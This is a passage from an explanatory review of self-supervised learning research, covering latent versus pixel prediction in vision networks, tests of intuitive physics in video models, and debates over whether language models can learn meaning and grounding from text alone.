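| 2 | Object | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In case 1, the alterations change the brightness at random but leave the object unchanged. Latent prediction keeps the object, while reconstruction still keeps the background. In case 2, the alterations disturb the object, perhaps because some crops cut off part of it, but leave a faint texture unchanged. Latent prediction keeps the texture because it is exactly the same across views. Reconstruction keeps the object because the texture hardly affects the pixels.

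Van Assel and colleagues prove the general version. Badly chosen alterations harm reconstruction less than latent prediction when the irrelevant features are weak, and more when they are strong. With only one relevant feature, "weak" and "strong" mean having less or more variance than that feature. Both methods need alterations that disturb the irrelevant features enough, and more images can't make up for alterations that don't. Training on labels doesn't require such alterations, because with enough examples the network can learn from the labels which features are irrelevant.

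The researchers recommend latent prediction for most real photographs, where backgrounds vary a lot. They also tested standard networks on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise or pixelation. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its classification accuracy on average, while two latent methods, DINO and BYOL, lost 10.5% and 12.4%. This result agrees with the theory, although the networks differed in more than their prediction targets (BYOL's also had a different architecture). *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a toy linear system, where models that reconstruct their input failed in the presence of a high-variance distraction but a probabilistic form of latent prediction did not.

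This theory also shows how much latent prediction can depend on human choices. Someone has to decide that brightness is irrelevant and then vary it between views. Ignoring brightness helps a network recognise cats, but may make it worse at judging the direction of light or the slope of a surface.

### A stronger case for pixels

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, argue that the masked autoencoder's weaknesses came largely from its design. Their network, Pixio, has no latent target at all. They made four changes:

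- **Larger hidden areas.** The original method hides single patches, so the network can often copy colours and textures from next door. Pixio hides blocks of 4 by 4 patches.
- **A deeper decoder.** In a 32-block encoder trained the original way, the most useful features appeared as early as block 20. The later blocks were apparently helping the small decoder to produce pixels. Pixio's decoder has 32 blocks instead of 8.
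- **More summary tokens.** Pixio adds eight extra tokens, rather than one, that can collect information about the whole picture.
- **More varied data.** Pixio trained on 2 billion images from the web instead of the 1.3 million in ImageNet. Images that were hard to reconstruct appeared more often, and the researchers removed many that consisted mostly of text.

Tests of the separate changes support this explanation. The tests measured classification accuracy by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours in the encoder's output belong to the same ImageNet class. With smaller-scale training, the deeper decoder raised accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%. Hiding blocks of 2 by 2 patches, with the original decoder, raised accuracy by 19 points and reduced errors in estimating depth by 16%. Very large blocks gave poor results because the network could no longer predict what they hid.

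The larger collection of images doesn't explain all of Pixio's improvement either. Trained on the same 2 billion images, the original design reached 37.9% on the classification test, while a smaller version of Pixio reached 59.5%.

They then compared Pixio with DINOv3, a leading latent method also from Meta. In the table, Pixio's encoder has 631 million weights and DINOv3's has 841 million. In the depth and segmentation tests, the encoders stayed fixed and only a new output network learned the task. Segmentation means assigning each pixel to a category, such as road or sky.

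| Task | Measure | Original masked autoencoder | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in indoor scenes | Error (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Depth in driving scenes | Error (lower is better) | 2.740 | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| Camera position from two indoor pictures | Score (higher is better) | 65.6 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Segmentation of everyday scenes | Score (higher is better) | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
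| Segmentation of satellite images | Score (higher is better) | 50.2 | 55.3 | 54.7 |

The camera test is part of a larger set on three-dimensional reconstruction, where Pixio did better on most measures. Pixio also averaged 78.4% on four sets of robot-control tasks, compared with 75.3% for DINOv3.

Pixio did worse in some other tests. When the researchers trained whole networks to estimate depth on synthetic pictures and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of images, Pixio was slightly behind on driving scenes. On scenes from an animated film, its relative error was 0.535, against 0.393 for DINOv3, though the two were level on another measure. Pixio also trailed when a linear classifier used the fixed encoder's output to recognise ImageNet classes, but the gap narrowed considerably when the last encoder block was also trained.

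The ImageNet comparison isn't quite fair to Pixio, because ImageNet pictures made up about 10% of DINOv3's training data and Pixio's data did not deliberately include any. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, a version trained only on ImageNet scored 77.2% on the nearest-neighbour test, compared with 59.5% for the version trained on web images, but it was worse at estimating depth and at segmentation.

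Pixio therefore shows that pixel training can produce competitive features. It doesn't refute the theory about variance, which concerns what a network keeps when its capacity is limited and the task is recognition. Estimating depth depends on shading, edges and perspective, which a network also needs to fill in missing pixels.

*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) gave several methods the same videos, the same image encoder and 80,000 training steps each. Training in the style of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, gave the best results overall. Adding pixel prediction on video improved classification and segmentation, but made the network worse at tracking objects and working out how the camera had moved, both of which depend on geometry. This more controlled comparison doesn't support a neat division in which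 pixel prediction teaches geometry and latent prediction teaches categories.

That was far less training than usual, which may put pixel methods at a disadvantage if they learn useful features late. The comparison shows only what works with little training, so Pixio is better evidence of what pixel prediction can achieve with a lot of it.

### Measuring surprise at impossible events

Video shows objects moving, colliding and disappearing behind one another, which a single picture cannot. Psychologists test what infants expect of objects by showing them pairs of similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test for V-JEPA, a video network from Meta that learns by latent prediction.

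V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with large blocks hidden, and predicts the vectors for the hidden parts. In the test, it received the first frames of a clip and predicted the vectors for the next ones. "Surprise" was the distance between the predicted vectors and the ones the encoder computed from the actual frames. Each pair of clips had one possible event and one impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and vanishing. The network passed if the impossible clip gave the larger distance. It had no training on such pairs.

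V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98%, 66% and 62% of pairs on three benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts masked pixels, and two chatbot models from 2024 that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. The researchers tested the chatbot models differently, by asking them which clip was impossible.

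The ability didn't require much video or a very large network. A version of V-JEPA trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of tutorials still scored above 70% on every property in the first benchmark, and one with 115 million weights scored above 85%. The kind of video mattered more, since training only on short clips of hand movements and similar actions gave results near chance.

V-JEPA's successes were also uneven. A medium-sized version was good at detecting objects that vanish or change shape, but on some benchmarks it was no better than untrained networks at detecting changes of colour, impossible collisions or objects that pass through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the network processes too few frames per second to capture them. They also chose the length of the opening segment that gave each model its best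 score on each property, so these are best-case results.

The comparison between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target, since the two networks were trained on different data. Measuring prediction error may also disadvantage pixel methods, because a vanished ball changes only a few pixels, while small errors in predicting texture and lighting occur all over the picture. VideoMAEv2 could therefore contain information about the ball that its total error doesn't reveal.

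### Physical information that prediction error misses

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish possible from impossible events from video models' activations. The simplest was a linear probe on the average activation over the whole clip. The most powerful used attention, so it could compare activations from different moments.

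The networks were tested on two demanding benchmarks. Each IntPhys2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and it counts as correct only if both possible clips score as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. In Minimal Video Pairs, the probe has to classify both clips of a closely matched pair correctly, and guessing would succeed one time in four. The table gives the percentage correct for each network's best layer.

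| Network | Training target | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attention | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent vectors | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent vectors | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | Video generation | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

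Neither latent prediction nor pixel prediction did better on both tests. V-JEPA, which predicts latents, scored highest on the video pairs, while VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, scored highest on IntPhys2. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE networks of the same size, V-JEPA's lead on the pairs was statistically significant, but most other differences were not. The IntPhys2 scores are imprecise because the test set has only 51 scenes and results varied a good deal between runs.

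The clips in the second benchmark come from the same three collections that Garrido and colleagues used. VideoMAEv2's prediction error barely distinguished possible from impossible clips in those collections, yet an attention probe on its activations classified almost 90% of the pairs correctly, compared with only 36% for a linear probe. This suggests that the network contains relevant information that its pixel error doesn't show, though the attention probe may have learned part of the distinction itself from the nearly 3,000 labelled pairs it was trained on.

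Punzo and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the networks use this information.

### What a large prediction error means

Prediction error depends on what the network uses to predict, but it can be large for reasons unrelated to physics. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right of a post, and a network represents its final position as −1 or +1. Under squared error, the single prediction that minimizes the expected error is 0, directly behind the post. Both possible outcomes then give an error of 1, while the impossible outcome of the ball passing straight through the post would give an error of 0.

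Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error tracks physical possibility or just a particular kind of movement. They rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Larger average error |
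|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Ball stops |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible | Ball stops |

The network's error was larger on average when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The network would therefore have seemed to detect impossible events in a test that used only the gap, but its average error would have been larger for possible events in a test that used only the platform. A fixed threshold for calling an event impossible, chosen on separate videos, gave an overall accuracy of 53.9%. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform.

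Appearance also affected the error. In realistic clips of objects interacting, replacing a short stretch of video with one repeated frame usually raised the error, and darkening a whole clip lowered it. In models that also receive an agent's actions, giving the wrong action increased the error, as it should, but so did changing an object's colour.

The platform test covers one kind of simulated scene and concerns solid objects, for which Garrido and colleagues had also found V-JEPA weak, so it doesn't overturn their results on vanishing objects. But it shows that a high score on matched pairs isn't enough to treat the error as a general detector of impossible events. To justify that use, the error would have to be higher when a movement is impossible in its setting than when the same movement is possible in another.

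Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise impossible events in IntPhys2. The probe on V-JEPA 2 was right 58% of the time and the one on VideoMAE's successor 49%, with 50% expected by chance. Latent prediction had a modest advantage, but the networks again differed in architecture and training data.

### Do video generators learn physical laws?

Video generators have to produce realistic movement in every pixel. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn to recover a clean video from versions with different amounts of noise. To generate a video, the model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. This lets it produce one sharp outcome, whereas a model trained with squared error to predict the video in a single step would blur several possible outcomes together.

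LTX-Video, the generator in Punzo and colleagues' study, scored lowest of all the networks with the attention probe, though its linear scores were among the best. Its activations contain information about physical plausibility, but having to generate video didn't make that information easier to recover than in the other networks. One generator isn't enough to draw a conclusion about all of them, and Garrido and colleagues point out that outsiders can't examine most of the leading ones.

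Researchers can learn more by training a generator on a world whose laws they know, as Bingyi Kang and colleagues did in 2024 with simulated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided. Their generators predicted new videos accurately when speeds and sizes stayed within the range of the training data, but failed outside that range, even when the models were larger. More varied training data improved predictions for new combinations of familiar elements. The generators often seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general law.

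A generated video can look physically correct because the model has seen many similar events, so realistic output is weak evidence about what the model would produce in an unfamiliar situation. Similarly, the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted accurately without applying one general law.

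## What can text alone not convey?

A video shows a ball rolling whether or not anyone thinks the ball is worth mentioning. Text contains only what people chose to write, in words that look nothing like the things they stand for. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a language model trained only on text therefore has no way to learn what the text means, however much of it there is. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

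### The octopus argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. It consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey, such as getting someone to open a window.
2. A language model's training data contain only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form.
3. The expressions alone don't carry enough information to work out what they are paired with.

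If all three are true, the model can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller also predict that a sensitive enough test of its behaviour would show that it hasn't.

The first premise is a definition and the second describes the training, so the dispute is mostly about the third, which Bender and Koller support with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send the kind of praise B used to send, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no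 useful answer.

The octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects or give good advice. The second failure depends heavily on what it has read. A and B mostly exchanged trivial notes, while a model trained on the web has processed survival guides. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!", but a bad answer from a 2019 model is weak evidence about the limits of text.

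"Climbing towards NLU" argues that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But networks trained on sequences don't only memorise. Othello-GPT made legal moves in games with an opening that was absent from its training data.

Another reply is that meaning lies partly in the relations among words. Someone who knows how "Tuesday" relates to "Monday", "week" and "yesterday" knows most of what there is to know about it. Qiu (2025) reports that human-like conceptual structure can emerge from language prediction alone, and that this structure matches people's judgments and patterns of brain activity. Bender and Koller accept that models learn such relations but call them only a reflection of meaning. The dispute is then partly about the word "meaning". The question of which facts about the world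 a body of text determines has a clearer answer.

### Two worlds with the same text

Let W₁ and W₂ be two possible worlds. If every possible text T has the same probability in both, Bayes' rule gives

P(W₁ | T) / P(W₂ | T) = P(W₁) / P(W₂).

Reading the text doesn't change the odds, and neither more text nor a larger network will help. The fair coin and the die read as odd or even were an example of this.

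For a case with words, suppose a harbour keeper writes one word a day to record the colour of a signal lamp.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a red lamp | 70% | 30% |
| Days with a green lamp | 30% | 70% |
| Word for red | mip | tov |
| Word for green | tov | mip |
| Days with "mip" in the log | 70% | 70% |

If the days are independent, a log with k "mip"s in n days has probability 0.7ᵏ · 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ in both worlds. A network can predict the log as well as possible and represent which of two states the lamp is in, but it can't find out which state is red.

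More text can narrow down the possibilities. If the keeper also writes "mip, ships waited", the network can learn which state goes with waiting. English has so many such links that probably very few word swaps would leave all its statistics unchanged. But links between words can't convey what red looks like. Seeing a red lamp on a single "mip" day would rule out World 2.

Even pictures without captions could help. In a pile of undated photographs of the lamp, 70% would show red in World 1 and 30% in World 2, so the network could match the words to the colours by frequency. This wouldn't work if each colour appeared half the time. Bender and Koller imagine a similar test, which they consider impossible, in which a model learns from English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs, then answers questions about a new photograph. The lamp example suggests that success depends on how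 much structure the text and photographs share, and the partial agreement between vision and language networks suggests that they share some.

### What writers' habits reveal

Bender and Koller also ask whether a model trained only on Java programs could learn to run them. One objection is that programs often contain assertions, lines that check whether two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually write assertions they expect to pass, so the text carries some information about what the programs do.

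*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much meaning a learner can acquire from this information. Its idealised learner can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner must then represent each expression so that a second program can use the representations to determine which expressions are equal.

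The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value in all contexts, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+6", it checks all possible strings, from shortest to longest, until it finds one that equals "2+6". That string is "8", so "2+6", "4+4" and "8" all get the same representation. The learner can thus identify equal expressions without any contact with eight objects.

Learning from text alone can fail if values depend on context. Suppose programs check whether a number n is less than M, a constant whose value the text never gives. The learner tries n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the check is true each time. M could be infinite, which would make the check always true, or it could be 1,001. However many numbers the learner tries, some finite M larger than all of them would also fit the answers.

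This proof requires the learner to be right in every context. If n had an upper limit, the learner could find the relevant value of M by repeatedly halving the range. Someone who watched the programs run without knowing M would face the same problem, so the theorem is as much about finite evidence as about text. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect them to be harder.

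Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more positive result. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) = p(x followed by x).

For example, suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one or two, and speakers have three sentences.

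| John's cats | True sentences |
|---|---|
| None | "He has no cat" |
| One | "He has a cat" |
| Two | "He has a cat", "He has two cats" |

A speaker says "He has two cats" and then "He has a cat" with probability 1/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/12. The speaker says "He has two cats" twice with the same probability, so "He has two cats" entails "He has a cat". The reverse entailment does not hold, because the speaker says "He has a cat" and then "He has two cats" with probability 1/12, but says "He has a cat" twice with probability 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12.

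The researchers prove a similar rule for speakers who try to be informative and brief. Both rules require accurate probabilities. They estimate that getting these by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to test entailment between four-word sentences, and 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A network would need to generalise to do this with less text.

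In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the second rule on real language models, including Llama-2. It detected entailment better than chance on several standard datasets, but only after they reversed its sign. The theory assumes that speakers avoid sentences that add nothing new, and predicts that at most about one sentence in 100,000 will follow from those just before it. In real text, at least one in 1,000 did. So models pick up information about entailment, but interpreting their probabilities with the wrong theory of how people write leads to the wrong conclusion.

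### Why green bananas get more attention

People rarely write that a banana is yellow, because their readers already know. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this kind of mismatch between text and the world.

Suppose people write about 1,000 bananas, of which 900 are yellow and 100 green. They mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones, so the text contains nine yellow bananas and 30 green ones. The counts would be the same if 77% of the bananas were green and writers mentioned the colour of 3.9% of bananas, whether yellow or green. A reader can't tell the two worlds apart from these counts alone, but can with the help of other sentences, such as "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen".

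In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only models arrange colour words with a colour space based on human perception. They found a significant match, so text conveys something about which colours resemble each other. In another 2021 study, Cory Paik and colleagues collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 everyday objects. The predictions of text-only models followed the skewed frequencies in text more closely than they followed these judgments, and models also trained on images did better. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so they are limited evidence of how often today's models get such facts wrong.

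### Comparing models with people

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from two large groups of people. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a thing is, or how much people experience it through smell or through moving their legs. The models' ratings matched people's less closely for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, and least closely for movement.

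The correlations in the table come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, and may differ from the published figures. GPT-3.5 learned from text, while GPT-4 also learned from images.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
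| Movement of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 improved most on the features that people's ratings link most closely to vision (a correlation of 0.77). The correlation was weaker when the researchers replaced vision with features less related to it. Training on images is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI has published little about how GPT-4 differs from the earlier model, and GPT-4's ratings of leg movements also improved.

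GPT-4's ratings for touch, taste, vision, internal bodily sensations and hand movements agreed with individual people's ratings about as well as those people's ratings agreed with one another. GPT-4 had never tasted anything, but text can convey that people experience lemons through taste, so high agreement on these ratings doesn't require anything like the experience itself.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which fine-tuning a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings. The model may already have had relevant information that its numerical answers didn't reflect, although the fine-tuning also supplied new information. But the gap also appears in tasks other than rating. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent difference between people and 21 models in two experiments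 that collected properties of abstract concepts.

### Which texts help a model to see?

Xu's group couldn't control their models' training data. For *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models from different kinds of text. Each model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 30 billion tokens of a single kind, such as code, law or food. They then connected each model to the same image encoder, trained the connection on a million captioned images, and fine-tuned the models on 3.5 million examples, about 2 million of which included images. Because every model received the same images, differences in their visual skills should come from the text.

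Models trained on code, mathematics or academic writing did well on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations, and so did models trained on texts about art or food. When the researchers varied the mixture, the average score kept improving as they increased the share of text that involves reasoning, up to 75%. Descriptions of how things look helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. The best mixture, with about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, scored 32.7% on average, compared with 30.7% for the worst mixture in that search. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

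For perception, or recognising what is in a picture, general web text was the best single text source, especially for small and medium-sized objects. Perception also depended more than reasoning did on the image encoder and on fine-tuning with images, while reasoning text helped with all three encoders tested.

Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from text carries over to images. They also had the models explain their answers, and another language model judged whether the explanations were sound. As the share of code rose from 0 to 100%, the share of explanations judged sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, a clear increase but still a small minority.

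In a larger test, researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models on a trillion tokens each. One model's training data favoured language tasks, and the other's contained more reasoning text.

| Type of visual task | Language mixture | More reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| General perception | 46.92 | 49.59 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 |
| Knowledge and multi-step problems | 28.35 | 29.02 |
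| Spatial and abstract tasks | 46.31 | 46.59 |
| Overall | 37.32 | 38.64 |

The second mixture did better overall, but it gained most on the two perception categories and least on the two that depend on reasoning, the opposite of what one would expect from the smaller experiments. The text does seem to help, but the division between reasoning and perception may be less neat than the researchers suggest.

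### Can a reader learn what causes what?

Records of what happened often don't determine what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a machine has two lights, P and Q. Each is on half the time, and they match 80% of the time. The records would look the same whether P controls Q or Q controls P. But if someone switches P on by hand, Q will be on 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

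A network that learns only from such records can't tell the cases apart. But text also describes experiments. Suppose someone writes, "I switched P on ten times, and Q was on eight times." This result is about seven times as likely if P controls Q:

(0.8⁸ · 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9.

A reader who trusts a report of an action learns something about its effect without performing it. Assertions in code similarly record what a program should return for a given input.

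A reader of experimental reports can't choose which experiment to do next. Reporting bias can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, if people write up only the trials in which an effect appeared. Skills such as balancing a tray involve many small corrections that people make but can't describe. Text may therefore convey a great deal about causes in medicine or engineering and much less about how to move a hand.

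### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and co-author of the study on reconstruction and perception, draws a much stronger conclusion. In September 2026, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* introduced his talk at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, with the claim that language and tokens alone will never get AI across the threshold of the physical world. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded a company to build what he calls world models, systems that predict the consequences of actions. This use of the term is more demanding than the one that covers internal states that track hidden variables.

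One of his arguments is about quantity. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he estimated that the internet's public text amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through vision in four years. At 11 waking hours a day, the child takes in about 1.7 million bytes per second. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since much of what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next. V-JEPA learned to detect some impossible events from only 128 hours of video. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without visual input, though they touch things, move around and learn the effects of their actions in other ways.

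His argument about actions is stronger. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* reports his view that language models repeat how people write about consequences without simulating them, and that they can't plan by searching through possible actions. The article's example is a question about whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there too. Writers rarely state something so obvious, but it can be inferred from the many descriptions of people driving to car washes. This one example therefore can't show whether the text lacked the necessary information or the models failed to use it.

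LeCun still considers language models useful for code, mathematics and other work in which language supports the reasoning, and he would keep them as the language component of a larger system.

The abilities of current models don't show whether text alone is enough for human-level intelligence, because many of these models also learn from images and from reinforcement. If such a model answers a question about a photograph correctly, it may be using what it learned from images. If it learned to write programs by running them and being rewarded for the results, it has learned from the consequences of its own outputs. LeCun could therefore be right that training only on text won't produce human-level intelligence, even if systems developed from language models reach it with the help of other data. The successes of such systems are evidence against his broader claim that language models are a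 dead end, but not against his claim about text.
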